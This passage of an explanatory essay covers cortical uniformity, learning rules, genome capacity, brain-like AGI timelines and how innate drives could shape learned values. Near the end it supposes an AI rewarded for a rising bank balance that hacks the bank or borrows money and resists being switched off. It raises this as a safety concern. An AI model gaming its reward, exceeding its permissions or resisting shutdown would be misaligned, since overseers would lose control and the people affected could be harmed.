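A synapse could detect the change if it contained two competing enzymes, a fast one that strengthens it and a slower one that weakens it. In 2026, Jang and colleagues, including O'Reilly, tested a prediction of this idea. They stimulated pairs of connected neurons outside the body for a fifth of a second, ten times, and sometimes changed the rate halfway through.

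| First half | Second half | Effect on the connection |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per second | 50 per second | Stronger |
| 50 per second | 25 per second | Weaker |
| 25 per second | 25 per second | No net change |
| 50 per second | 50 per second | No net change |

The last row is the most informative. A simple Hebbian rule predicts that this connection should have grown stronger, because the two cells were most active together in that condition. The experiment therefore supports O'Reilly's account of the synapse and counts against simple versions of Hawkins's rule, but it didn't test whether the thalamus supplies predictions and outcomes in a living animal. Repeating it in tissue from visual, motor and prefrontal cortex would be a useful next step. The same pattern in all three would be more direct evidence for a shared learning rule than any experiment on rewired animals.

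O'Reilly also describes a second, faster kind of learning in the output cells of layer 5, and says it is unclear what signal trains them. In his account, the cortex may therefore have two learning rules, which is compatible with a uniform cortex as long as every area has both.

He argues more broadly that backpropagation is the only method that has been shown to scale to something like human intelligence, so the cortex must approximate it. He considers Hebbian learning too weak to train a brain with many stages of processing. Leadholm and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by pointing out that much of the cortex's processing passes through few stages, and that networks trained by backpropagation tend to overwrite what they learned earlier. How the brain could carry out backpropagation was still an open question in 2019, according to *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*.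 O'Reilly has a plausible answer, but a method's success on computers is only limited evidence that the brain uses it.

### Ten computations and one algorithm

Marcus thinks the search for a single algorithm may be a mistake. In *The atoms of neural computation* (2014), Marcus, Marblestone and Dean point out that after nearly four decades, neuroscientists still hadn't agreed on whether a canonical circuit exists. In *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), they suggest that the cortex has a range of building blocks, much as a microprocessor has a set of basic instructions. They list ten computations the cortex seems to need, with possible mechanisms and locations, and call the list a preliminary guess.

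Byrnes (2020), in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, tried to explain all ten computations with one algorithm. He proposed that the cortex builds many small models, each of which predicts whether other models or inputs are active. Compatible models can combine, so "purple" and "jar" become "purple jar". The table gives six of the ten computations. One row mentions the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum.

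| Computation | Where Marcus and colleagues place it | Byrnes's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Coding inputs efficiently | Sensory and other systems | All signals travelling forward through the cortex get recoded into one standard format |
| Working memory | Prefrontal cortex | Active models fade gradually |
| Decision making | Prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia | The basal ganglia boost whichever pattern promises most reward |
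| Gain control (scaling responses up or down) | Many cortical areas | It is part of the shared algorithm |
| Putting events in order | Language, motor and prefrontal areas | Every model can include time |
| Variable binding | Prefrontal and other higher areas | Models combine into larger ones |

Some of these computations are compatible with a single cortical algorithm. If gain control happens in many areas, it could be one step of that algorithm. Decision making depends partly on the basal ganglia, so the cortex doesn't have to do all of it.

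Working memory is harder to explain, because gradual fading doesn't account for how someone can hold a phone number in mind through an interruption and then drop it at will. Byrnes says he hadn't looked into the question. Artificial networks suggest a better answer. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) used backpropagation to train networks whose cells feed back onto one another. The networks learned to report whether the sum of the most recent digits, up to 40 of them, in a stream of 0s and 1s was odd or even. A general learning rule can therefore produce memory if the wiring allows activity to persist. But the wiring may have to differ between areas. In O'Reilly's earlier model, LEABRA, frontal areas hold information and the basal ganglia control what enters.

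Variable binding means attaching a particular item to a role, such as "dog" to the subject of a sentence. Byrnes's example is "You jump", in which a model of "you" fits a noun's place and a model of "jump" fits a verb's. It is harder to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", because the same three word models are active in both and the cortex must also record which noun has which role. Byrnes's models can represent order, but he doesn't show how they would learn to do this for any pair of nouns. Marcus and colleagues mention a network that came close, the Neural Turing Machine (2014), which had a memory it could read and write. After training by gradient descent, the general method that backpropagation is used for, it seemed to have learned procedures that require variable binding. So a network can probably acquire this ability too with one learning rule, though engineers had supplied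 the Neural Turing Machine with a suitable memory.

A list of computations is weak evidence about learning rules, because one rule can train circuits that compute different things. Marcus and colleagues make a stronger argument that areas could look alike and still learn differently. Two layer 5 cells might have the same shape but different molecular tags. One could connect to partners with a matching molecule, while the other adjusts its connections by a Hebbian rule. Surveys based on the shapes and positions of cells would miss this. The differences they cite between areas are less decisive. For example, most excitatory synapses in the cortex weaken briefly with repeated use, whereas some in frontal cortex briefly strengthen. This may help frontal cortex hold information, but a change that fades quickly isn't a rule for long-term learning.

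Byrnes later added a warning that he wrote the reply early in his neuroscience education and that it "has a number of mistakes and confusions". He keeps it online only for historical interest and doesn't list the mistakes. The reply is best read as a sketch of how one algorithm might do the ten things on the list. Nobody has built that algorithm and shown that it can do them all.

### What artificial networks add

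In 2014, Marcus and colleagues also objected that deep learning had made little progress in reasoning or understanding language. That objection no longer holds, because large language models do both. These models rely on the transformer, an architecture that engineers also use for images, speech and robot control. DeepMind's Gato (2022) was a single transformer that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Marblestone had moved in this direction by 2016, when he, Wayne and Kording wrote in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* that artificial networks often begin with "simple and relatively uniform initial architectures" and gain their abilities by reducing a cost function.

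These systems show that a uniform learner can be enough for tasks as different as language and vision, but they don't show that evolution produced one. Engineers also use many specialised designs successfully, and modern transformers train on far more text than any child hears.

Artificial networks trained to classify images sometimes develop units that respond like cells in the visual cortex, and those trained to navigate sometimes develop units that respond like grid cells. This may mean that the brain uses a similar algorithm, but the resemblance could also come from the task, if most good solutions to it have such units. The cortex and artificial networks also differ in structure. *The neuroscience of transformers* points out that the cortex has extensive feedback and sideways connections, whereas many of the most successful early deep networks passed signals mainly in one direction when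 in use.

### Counting the bits in the genome

Another argument starts from the size of the genome, which seems too small to specify a brain in detail. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, gives the figures for this calculation:

1. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, which is 2 bits of information, so the genome can hold about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes.
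2. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or about 100 trillion synapses.
3. To pick out one neuron among 100 billion takes log₂(10¹¹) bits, or about 37.
4. A list of where every synapse leads would therefore take 37 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 460,000 gigabytes.

The list is about 600,000 times too large for the genome, slightly less than the "six orders of magnitude" that Zador states. If each synapse could connect only to one of 10,000 nearby neurons, it would need about 13 bits instead of 37, but the list would still be about 220,000 times too large. The real shortfall is greater, because the genome also has to build the rest of the body.

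A genome can be large enough to specify every connection in a small nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a full table of which neuron connects to which needs about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million.

The human genome therefore can't contain a complete wiring list. But the calculation doesn't show that the cortex starts out blank or uniform, because a short rule can specify a very large network. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can build a grid of any size.

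Zador uses the calculation to argue against relying on learning alone. He points out that some artificial networks need about 10 million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every second for almost four months to get that many. Yet a colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig. Zador concludes that evolution has already done most of the learning and passes on the results as rules for wiring the brain.

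His examples are good evidence for innate behaviour but weak evidence about the cortex, since spiders don't have one and the brainstem could guide a colt's first steps. He also cites the cortical region for faces as a likely innate scaffold, although the 2017 experiment on face-deprived monkeys had already made that view harder to defend. He is sympathetic to uniformity, noting that visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring and suggesting that a small genome may favour general circuits that evolution can reuse. His critique is therefore mainly a challenge to learning from scratch.

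### Compact rules for specialised circuits

Researchers can test in software whether a small genome could specify a circuit that works before any learning. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador (2024), used a small network to represent the genome and a large one to represent the brain. Each neuron in the large network has a label, like a set of molecular tags. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

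The researchers trained the large network briefly on handwritten digits, adjusted the small one to reproduce its connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated this 500 times. The large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and the small one had 1,973, or 322 times fewer. A newly built large network recognised 94 percent of digits before any training of its own. Guessing would give 10 percent, and a fully trained network reached 98 percent. On colour photographs of cats, aeroplanes and other subjects, a large network built from one 92 times smaller recognised 76 percent before training, compared with 89 percent after full training.

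This is the main reason the genome calculation can't refute evolved modularity. At 32 bits per number, the digit rule would need about 63,000 bits. Two hundred such rules, one for each area of the human cortex, would fill about 0.2 percent of the genome. An innate circuit for grammar would surely need more bits than one for digits, but the genome has room for several such circuits.

The model has limits as an analogy for evolution. What the large network learns passes directly into its "genome", which doesn't happen in animals. The compression also falls far short of 600,000 times, although a network for one video game still worked well when compressed about 3,500 times. Shuvaev and colleagues expect larger networks to compress further, because the length of a neuron's label grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

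Innate ability also helped learning less than one might expect. The networks for photographs started well but then improved no faster than others. A network with innate skill at digits learned to recognise clothing more slowly than a randomly initialised one, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. When the researchers reused parts of the photograph network to read house numbers, the early layers sped up learning and the last two slowed it down. This suggests that A1 in the rewired ferrets could have started with innate circuits and still learned to process vision, if those circuits detected general features and not specific sounds.

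Other models use rules closer to real development. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who used simulated evolution to adjust only the probability that one cell type connects to another. The resulting networks of spiking neurons could perform basic computations and control movement without learning. If real cortex works like this, differences in the mix of cell types between areas might matter more than if they only adjusted the settings of a shared algorithm. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome specifies a range for each connection and the value is drawn at random from that range, which accounts for some of the randomness of growth.

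Compact rules are equally compatible with a uniform cortex. Hamidi and colleagues built their memory networks by copying one module with its internal connections unchanged. Only the links between modules differed, and a small network generated them. Each module had 80 neurons, so adding one would otherwise have required 6,400 new connection strengths, but the generator barely had to grow. Earlier research had shown that copying the links as well didn't work. The design resembles what supporters of uniformity propose, a repeated circuit with different wiring between the copies.

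Repeating one design across the cortex takes up less of the genome than specifying several, which slightly favors the idea that the cortex is uniform. But nothing suggests that human evolution was short of genome space. Genomes can be much larger than ours, and the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times the size.

### Random mixing in granule cells

Byrnes has a different argument for learning from scratch, based on how the wiring varies between individuals rather than how much of it there is. It concerns granule cells, which are very small and numerous neurons in the cerebellum and part of the hippocampus. In the cerebellum, each granule cell receives only about four inputs, and which inputs it gets seems to be largely random at a fine scale. There are far more granule cells than incoming fibers, so the layer turns each incoming pattern into a much larger one made of random combinations,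 which makes similar patterns easier to tell apart. The Kenyon cells of the fruit fly do much the same with smells.

The randomness makes the output hard for an innate circuit to use. A granule cell that responds to a bent elbow and a loud noise in one animal may respond to something unrelated in its sibling. Evolution therefore can't set useful connection strengths in advance for the cell that receives this output, so that cell has to learn which combinations matter. Shuvaev and colleagues found something similar when they shuffled the connection strengths in their digit network. Its accuracy before training fell to chance, although the overall mix of strong and weak connections stayed the same.

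The argument is convincing where the mixing is random and the next cell needs to distinguish individual inputs. It does not rule out cruder innate responses. For instance, genes could still make a cell respond to a region's total activity if the large-scale wiring ensures that the region mostly receives touch signals. The argument is weaker for the neocortex than for the cerebellum and hippocampus. V1, for example, receives an orderly map of the retina, so evolution could in principle give its cells useful connections to particular points in that map.

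## What the evidence implies for AI timelines

Byrnes thinks a brain acquires most of its complexity by learning, so he disagrees with the many people who assume that this complexity puts brain-like AGI centuries away. An artificial network trained on images ends up with thousands of units that respond to different shapes and textures, but its engineers wrote only a fairly short training procedure. If the cortex is similar, anyone who wants to copy it has to find its learning procedure, which should be much easier than working out everything an adult brain contains.

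### From a simple algorithm to an early date

The argument has five steps, which depend on different claims about the cortex.

| Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Learning supplies most of an adult's knowledge and skills, so engineers don't have to design them | Learning from scratch, or something close to it |
| The learning algorithm is much simpler than what it learns | Neither uniformity nor learning from scratch; it is a claim about how general learners work |
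| Researchers have only one or a few such algorithms to discover | Uniformity, at least roughly |
| Engineers can copy or find suitable settings and large-scale wiring | Neither; it is a claim about how hard the engineering is |
| More neurons, computing power and experience supply much of the rest | Neither; the algorithm has to keep improving as it grows |

Byrnes defends the second step in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*. He argues that a learning algorithm has to rely on regularities found almost everywhere, such as that patterns recur and that things consist of smaller things. Human brains worked out quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing in our ancestors' lives, and he can't see how an intricate set of special-purpose mechanisms could have done that. This is a good reason to think the brain contains a general learner, but a weaker reason to think the learner is short enough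 to write down soon. The genome's limit of 0.75 gigabytes, though tiny for a brain, would still allow for an enormous computer program.

Byrnes says his case doesn't depend on uniformity, and he is mostly right. If the cortex ran five learning algorithms, researchers would have to find all five, but each could still be far simpler than an adult brain. A cortex with 50,000 algorithms, which his definition of learning from scratch also allows, might take centuries to understand, so his case does require the number to be fairly small. The surveys of cell types make a number that large unlikely, since most cortical areas share the same broad types, but they don't rule out several learning rules.

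The last step has some support from artificial networks, many of which improve greatly with size. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees fits it too, though humans may also have new circuits.

### Byrnes's estimate

Byrnes divides the work into three parts:

1. *Understanding the parts of the brain that learn.* He thinks this could take 5 years, 20 years or 100, and objects mainly to people who are certain that it can't happen soon.
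2. *Understanding enough of the steering parts.* A machine would not need hunger or a fear of spiders to be intelligent. It would probably need some curiosity, and something to direct its attention to people and language, since a merely curious machine might study the shapes of clouds forever. Byrnes thinks a competent researcher might manage this in a couple of tries, or might find it very hard.
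3. *Engineering and training.* He expects writing fast code, fixing faults and running the training to add only a couple of years.

In the January 2026 revision of *Two subsystems*, he estimated a total of 5 to 25 years, which would mean superintelligent brain-like AGI between about 2031 and 2051, though he added that it could take less time or more. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* (2026), he joked that he would bet on "between zero and infinity years". Almost all the uncertainty comes from the first part, because he thinks the other two could be quick.

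He had already given the same range in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), and he left it unchanged when he added a note to that essay in July 2026. He doesn't rule out the early end because AI can change quickly. Large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. He still doubts that brain-like AGI will arrive in under five years, judging by how far researchers have got and how fast they are moving. He allows for the later end because some useful ideas take a long time to find. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (Byrnes, 2023), he had argued more loosely that 10 or 20 years is enough time to invent and scale up techniques that don't yet exist.

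These numbers are judgements that nobody could calculate from the neuroscience. Evidence for uniformity or learning from scratch suggests that there is less to discover, but gives little indication of how long discovering it will take.

### Why the search could take longer

Mountcastle proposed a common cortical function in 1978, and 48 years later nobody knows what the algorithm is. Byrnes accepts this. He says there are dozens of conflicting theories about what each layer does, and that simulations of them are toy models with no practical use.

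To weigh this record crudely, suppose we know only that a search has lasted 48 years and that we are equally likely to be at any point in it. The chance that it ends within another *t* years is then *t*/(48 + *t*), or about 9 percent for 5 years and 34 percent for 25. Anyone who thinks success within 25 years is likely therefore needs a reason to expect faster progress than before. Some good reasons are that we have far more computing power and much better tools for recording from brains, but the record so far is discouraging.

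Byrnes replies that an idea can be simple and still hard to find. In 2025 he gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stayed unsolved since 1859 despite a million-dollar prize. He said its proof might turn out to be elegant. This answers people who think a simple algorithm would have been found by now, but it also weakens the case for an early date, because we can no longer infer from simplicity that the search will be short. According to a long reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, the core of language models could be explained in about 30 pages, yet they took many years of research.

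Much of the difficulty could also lie in the settings and large-scale wiring. The human cortex has about 180 distinguishable areas by one count, and Byrnes admits that their arrangement may be complicated. He expects engineers to copy it from published neuroscience, and thinks much of it is unnecessary because some infants recover fully from brain damage and some people live independently without a cerebellum. The evidence from infants is weaker than he suggests. Most children who have a stroke around birth have lasting problems, and when language shifts to other areas, they usually closely resemble the damaged ones. Copying the arrangement may also be hard, because a map of connections doesn't show how fast each one learns or which signals control it.

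### Cannell's forecast and the computing power required

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Cannell expected AGI to arrive around the time that artificial networks matched the brain in number of neurons and synapses. He wrote that a single graphics processor (GPU) could at the time run a network with about 10 million neurons and 10 billion synapses. The brain has about 10,000 times as many of each, so by this measure matching it would have taken roughly 10,000 such GPUs. Cannell concluded that a network of that size could soon be within a large organisation's reach and that AGI "could be surprisingly close".

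He gave no date, so his forecast is hard to score. He was right that simple, general learning methods would achieve far more with more computing power. But AI companies have since used much larger clusters to build systems that aren't copies of the cortex. His measure also favored the machines, because many synapses in those networks shared one stored number, whereas each synapse in a brain can change separately.

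A critic who replied to Cannell at the time pointed out that deep learning needed huge datasets, while people learn from much less. That gap remains, and Byrnes says language models train on tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of data. The brain must therefore have something these models lack, perhaps a better learning algorithm or better innate settings. If the settings explain the gap, finding the algorithm would solve less of the problem than Cannell and Byrnes hope.

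Byrnes thinks computing power is already plentiful. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that one gaming GPU could run an AGI as capable and as fast as a person, and could even train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take less than a thousandth of the computation language models needed in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so his figure is at most 2 × 10²². Ten high-end data-centre processors, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could finish that in about 23 days at full speed, which is roughly consistent with his guess of a couple of weeks.

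The guess depends on his opinions about what the brain computes, which nobody has established. The reply to his essay also argues that early versions would be much less efficient than the brain, perhaps by a factor of 1,000. That would cancel the saving, and the brain-like approach would again need about as much computing power as GPT-4. Several companies could easily afford that, so a lack of computing power is probably not what is holding the approach back.

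Efficiency matters more for how much warning we would get. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to look unimpressive until at most two years, and perhaps 30 person-years of work, before it becomes superintelligent. According to the reply, weaker, less efficient versions are likely to appear first on large clusters, probably in combination with language models. The reply also gives an estimate that the Go program AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computing to get from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best one. The reply is more convincing here, because companies with spare processors would have a strong reason to try an inefficient version early.

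### Whether language models make the brain-like route unnecessary

Language models reached their present abilities without a theory of the cortex. If they go on to do everything people hoped to get from brain-like AGI, the date when someone works out the cortical algorithm will matter much less.

In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Byrnes said that he no longer uses the word "plateau", because language models keep improving in many ways, and that he would probably have been surprised by how much they can do. But he thinks they can't keep building new concepts on top of other new concepts, as people did when they developed science over thousands of years. In comments on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026), he said there is a kind of "figuring things out" that they will never manage.

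His reason concerns where a model keeps what it knows. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, and these normally stay fixed while people use it. Anything new has to fit into the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. In a discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026), he proposes a test:

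1. Train a language model on data with all linear algebra removed, along with everything that depends on it.
2. Put linear algebra textbooks in its context window.
3. Ask it hard questions that the books don't answer.

Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. It passes the text through a fixed number of layers for each word it produces, and he thinks that is too few steps to understand matrices, then matrix multiplication, then the ideas that depend on both. A human student's brain would change over weeks of study, so she would return to the same page better prepared.

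One commenter objected that a model can write down explanations for itself and build on them, so its reasoning isn't limited to a single pass. Byrnes answered that the model would understand those notes no better than the original textbook. This seems too strong, since a model could write notes suited to the gaps in its understanding and try again when they don't help. Nobody has run the experiment, which would be one of the best tests of his view.

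Recent AI results in mathematics are the closest thing to a test so far. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved or made substantial progress on decades-old problems in fields from coding theory to high-dimensional geometry. A research version of Claude also made progress on a question connected to the Riemann hypothesis. In Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said this result seemed to provide the "new real idea" the problem needed.

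These results refute the view that AI can only repeat familiar solutions. Byrnes makes the narrower claim that mathematicians can follow the new results using concepts they already have, whereas a teenager needs years to get from a first course in number theory to the research frontier. A case in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* (2026) partly supports him, because ChatGPT solved the problem with a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply. Yet the mathematician Terence Tao said the proof had revealed "a new way to think about large numbers", which sounds like a new concept, if a modest one. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026), said that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics.

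So AI can produce new ideas, but it hasn't yet shown that it can develop a field for years by building on its own discoveries. Completing long tasks isn't enough to show this. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at some software tasks that take people years, as long as the results are easy to check and the work needs little new thinking. Byrnes also suggests a practical test of whether AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, but this test would take years to run and so could give little advance warning.

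Someone might also remove the limitation without copying the brain. Most language models don't remember one conversation in the next (Infinite Faculty, *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, 2026). Researchers are working on ways to update their weights from experience. One recent method from the company Sakana turns a document directly into a small change to the weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. The hard part is to keep making such changes for years without damaging what the model already knows.

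Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) discusses how different a "new paradigm" would have to be. Chatbots that reason step by step date from about 2024, the transformer from 2017 and neural networks from the 1950s. AGI will very likely still use neural networks, and a system that shares most of its design with today's models could arrive much sooner than one that shares only the basic idea. Byrnes expects AGI to come from a design only distantly related to today's models. The evidence about the cortex shows at most that a brain-like design works, as it does in people, so it can't establish that he is right.

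### Whether language models shorten the search

Even if language models never become AGI, they might help someone discover the algorithm that does. In 2025 Byrnes expected them to be useful research tools, comparable to programming libraries and search engines. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), a personal forecast posted online, agrees with him that language models won't be enough by themselves, but puts AGI only 2 to 10 years away because they will speed up the search for something better.

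The comparison with a search engine now looks too modest. In the February 2026 interview, Liron pointed to tests by the evaluator METR suggesting that AI agents could complete tasks lasting several hours. If, for illustration, help from such agents doubled the pace of all three parts of the work, Byrnes's range would shrink to between 2.5 and 12.5 years, close to the other forecast.

However, AI agents do best on long tasks when the results are easy to check. A half-right theory of the cortex may produce nothing useful, which makes it hard to tell from a wrong one. Experiments on living brains also take time, however quickly AI can analyse the results. The speed-up would be greatest if researchers could find the algorithm mostly by testing ideas in software. Byrnes thinks people will find it by experimenting with small models.

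Current brain-inspired systems are at about that stage. Monty, the program based on Hawkins's theory, recognises household objects but is a long way from language or planning. O'Reilly's account of how synapses learn has support from one experiment on pairs of neurons. Neither project is close to competing with language models, and Byrnes expects any new approach to struggle for money and attention until it can do something language models can't. The success of language models could therefore slow work on brain-like AI by drawing people away from it, though it also gives those who remain much better tools.

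## How hardwired signals could shape learned values

Anyone who builds an AI with the cortex's learning algorithm will also have to give it goals. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes argues that all human desires, even for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from innate drives. The AI's counterpart to these drives would be a reward function, the code that determines what earns reward, and the programmer could write anything there. Choosing a good reward function is hard because the things people would most like an AI to care about, such as honesty, are concepts it will learn only after the programmer has written that code.

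### Pointing at a concept that doesn't exist yet

To make an AI value trees, a programmer could let it learn about the world and then reward it for the number of trees it believes there are. This would require code that reads the concept of a tree out of the network. Nobody can write that code before training, because nobody yet knows which parts of the network will hold the concept or how they will encode it.

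The AI researcher Alex Turner gives this example in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) and argues that the genome has the same problem. Just as evolution can't attach a mouse's escape reflex to learned neurons in the visual cortex, genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. Nor can they directly reward thoughts about one's family or punish thoughts about cheating on a partner.

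Genes can make use of the senses, however. The cells that carry signals from the retina are in predictable places, so genes could connect them to a detector for cute faces and connect that detector to a reward. Getting from such crude detectors to abstract values is the hard part. In his Asterisk essay, Marblestone gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, and something innate presumably makes shame unpleasant, but the brainstem has no representation of what a scientist is. He calls this a version of the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the question of how abstract symbols connect to things in the world.

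One reader objected that Turner had overstated the difficulty of the problem. The reader argued that the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, so its concept of a threatening man with a weapon will already have links to older circuits for fear. Turner replied that he expected some of this to happen, but doubted that anyone knew it gave the genome access to abstract concepts. Byrnes has a detailed proposal for how it might give the genome that access.

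### How a taste becomes a desire

Byrnes's example is his own wish for another slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake he had eaten once, two years earlier. He explains it in four steps:

1. *A concept forms.* The cortex builds a model of the world by predicting what it will sense next. The model comes to include the idea of eating this cake.
2. *An innate circuit reacts.* At the first bite, hardwired circuits in the brainstem respond to the taste and texture, taking the body's current state into account, and produce saliva, hormones and reward.
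3. *A predictor learns.* Other cells, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, use activity in the cortex to predict what the innate circuits are about to do. They had predicted a mild reaction, so the innate circuits send them a correction. Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors and thinks there may be hundreds of them.
4. *The thought becomes attractive.* From then on, thinking about eating the cake makes the predictors signal that something good is coming. The innate circuits can act on this prediction as if it were the real event. They mark the thought as good, and the brain holds on to it.

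The brainstem never has to know what a cake is. It only has to react to tastes and correct the predictors.

A simplified calculation shows how the correction links the reaction to the right concept. Suppose a predictor adds up the weights of whichever concepts are active. "Dessert" has a weight of 2, because most desserts cause a reaction of strength 2, and "prinsesstårta" has a weight of 0. The first bite of prinsesstårta causes a reaction of 10, so the prediction of 2 is 8 too low. If each active weight changes by a quarter of the error, both rise by 2, to 4 and 2. The predictor then predicts too strong a reaction to other desserts, but each ordinary dessert lowers the "dessert" weight. After enough desserts of both kinds, "dessert" settles at 2 and "prinsesstårta" at 8.

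Byrnes also has to explain how wanting a cake leads to getting one. He suggests that thoughts become more attractive as they get closer to the real thing, from an idle daydream to a possible plan, a decision and finally lifting a forkful to the mouth. The brain keeps whichever thought is more attractive, so it tends to move towards eating the cake. He admits that he has no rigorous model of this step. A reader pointed out that vividly imagining the cake probably activates the idea of eating it more strongly than looking for a cash machine does, yet looking for the cash machine is more likely to lead to eating cake. Byrnes answered that people can tell plans from daydreams, so the cortex must contain some signal that distinguishes them, and the predictors would learn early in life that plans are more likely to lead to reward. This is plausible, but he doesn't say what the signal is.

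The innate circuits can also override a learned preference. Someone who feels sick may find even ordering a cake for next week unpleasant, because one predictor signals that the plan leads to eating. Similarly, the salt-deprived rats' need for salt changed the value of a taste they remembered as disgusting.

A 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, described by Marblestone, offers some support for the idea that a simple innate signal can teach a more complex concept. In the model, an infant has an innate detector for one thing making another move. The things that cause movement are usually hands, so the infant can use the detector to learn what hands look like. People tend to look at their hands as they use them, so an infant who can also find faces can then learn to tell where someone is looking. The fruit fly's mushroom body, which learns from about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron,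 also suggests that a brain can train many separate predictors. Marblestone still thinks the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated, and that testing it might take very large brain-mapping projects.

### From another person's pain to compassion

Compassion is harder to explain than a taste for cake, because no nerve carries another person's pain to one's own brainstem. Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes a circuit that could explain it. Suppose Zoe sees her friend Ahmed burn his hand.

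1. Innate detectors in Zoe's brainstem respond to his face or voice and turn on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person". A learned predictor can also turn it on when Ahmed is absent and she only thinks of him.
2. The signal directs her attention to Ahmed and, for a fraction of a second, away from her own body. The part of her cortex that represents feelings usually tracks her own. Now it settles on whatever best fits what she sees, which is pain.
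3. One of her predictors has learned from her own injuries that when her cortex represents pain, her innate circuits are about to register displeasure. It now predicts displeasure again.
4. Her innate circuits receive the "person" signal and the "displeasure" signal together. The combination tells them that somebody else is suffering.
5. If they class Ahmed as a friend, they produce a negative reward, and Zoe wants his pain to stop. If they class him as an enemy, the reward is positive and she enjoys it. How important he seems to her determines the size of the reward.

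Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want approval. It responds strongly when someone makes eye contact with you, which is usually when they are thinking about you. If Ahmed looks pleased whenever Zoe's circuit is most active, she learns to want him to be pleased with her.

None of these steps involves a concept of honesty. If Byrnes is right, a child could come to value honesty because lies hurt people she cares about and because those people dislike liars. Her honesty would depend on her upbringing as well as her drives, so a developer who copied the drives perfectly into a machine could still get a different result by training it differently.

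Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, but much less so about the compassion circuit, which he calls speculative and oversimplified at best. Nobody has found the neurons that would class someone as a friend or an enemy. He cites an experiment in which rats freed trapped companions only if they felt friendly towards them, but notes that rats might simply find the sound of a happy rat rewarding. The switch between friend and enemy also looks too simple. A reader of his follow-up, *Social drives 1* (2025), pointed out that people can feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier while still wanting the soldier's side to lose. A switch that could change from moment to moment might explain this, but it would make the theory harder to test.

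### Three groups of drives

Byrnes sorts the possible drives of a brain-like AI into three groups in *Two subsystems*.

| Group | Examples | Do people have them? | Does he expect them in brain-like AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for intelligence | Curiosity, attention to people and language | Yes | Yes |
| Other human drives | Sympathy, guilt, fairness, awe, hunger, fear of spiders | Mostly | Not by default |
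| Invented by programmers | Raising a bank balance, designing a better solar cell | No | Yes |

He thinks developers who simply follow their incentives will leave out sympathy, because an AI can be intelligent without it, nobody knows how the brain produces it, and an invented drive is easy to write and will seem to work. For example, a programmer who wants an AI to make money will probably reward it for a rising bank balance, and this will go well while the AI is weak. Once it is competent enough, it may find that it can also raise the balance by borrowing money or hacking into the bank. It would also have reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off, since that would stop it from raising the balance.

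Byrnes bases his claim that intelligence doesn't need sympathy mainly on people whose social feelings are unusual. He has known well a couple of high-functioning sociopaths who understood science and mathematics, made elaborate plans that succeeded, and could have answered questions about what is honourable, but weren't motivated by honour. He adds that autistic people, people with schizophrenia and a woman known as SM, who has no amygdala and few negative social emotions, all have general intelligence despite very different social drives.

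This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't require typical sympathy, but weaker evidence that a mind could do without social drives altogether. Byrnes says that the sociopaths he knew were more interested in manipulating people than toys, and an interest in people may have helped them learn language and much else as children. He allows for this by putting attention to people in the first group. SM is also an awkward example for him, because he thinks most of the amygdala learns from scratch. On his account, she may have normal innate drives but lack some of the predictors that connect them to what she knows.

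The prediction about developers is less certain. A company that sells an AI assistant has commercial reasons to make it seem considerate, so it would probably try to reward something like kindness from the start. Byrnes answers that trying isn't enough, because nobody knows how to write any drive that would reliably keep such an AI under control. This argument is stronger than the one about incentives because it also applies to careful developers.

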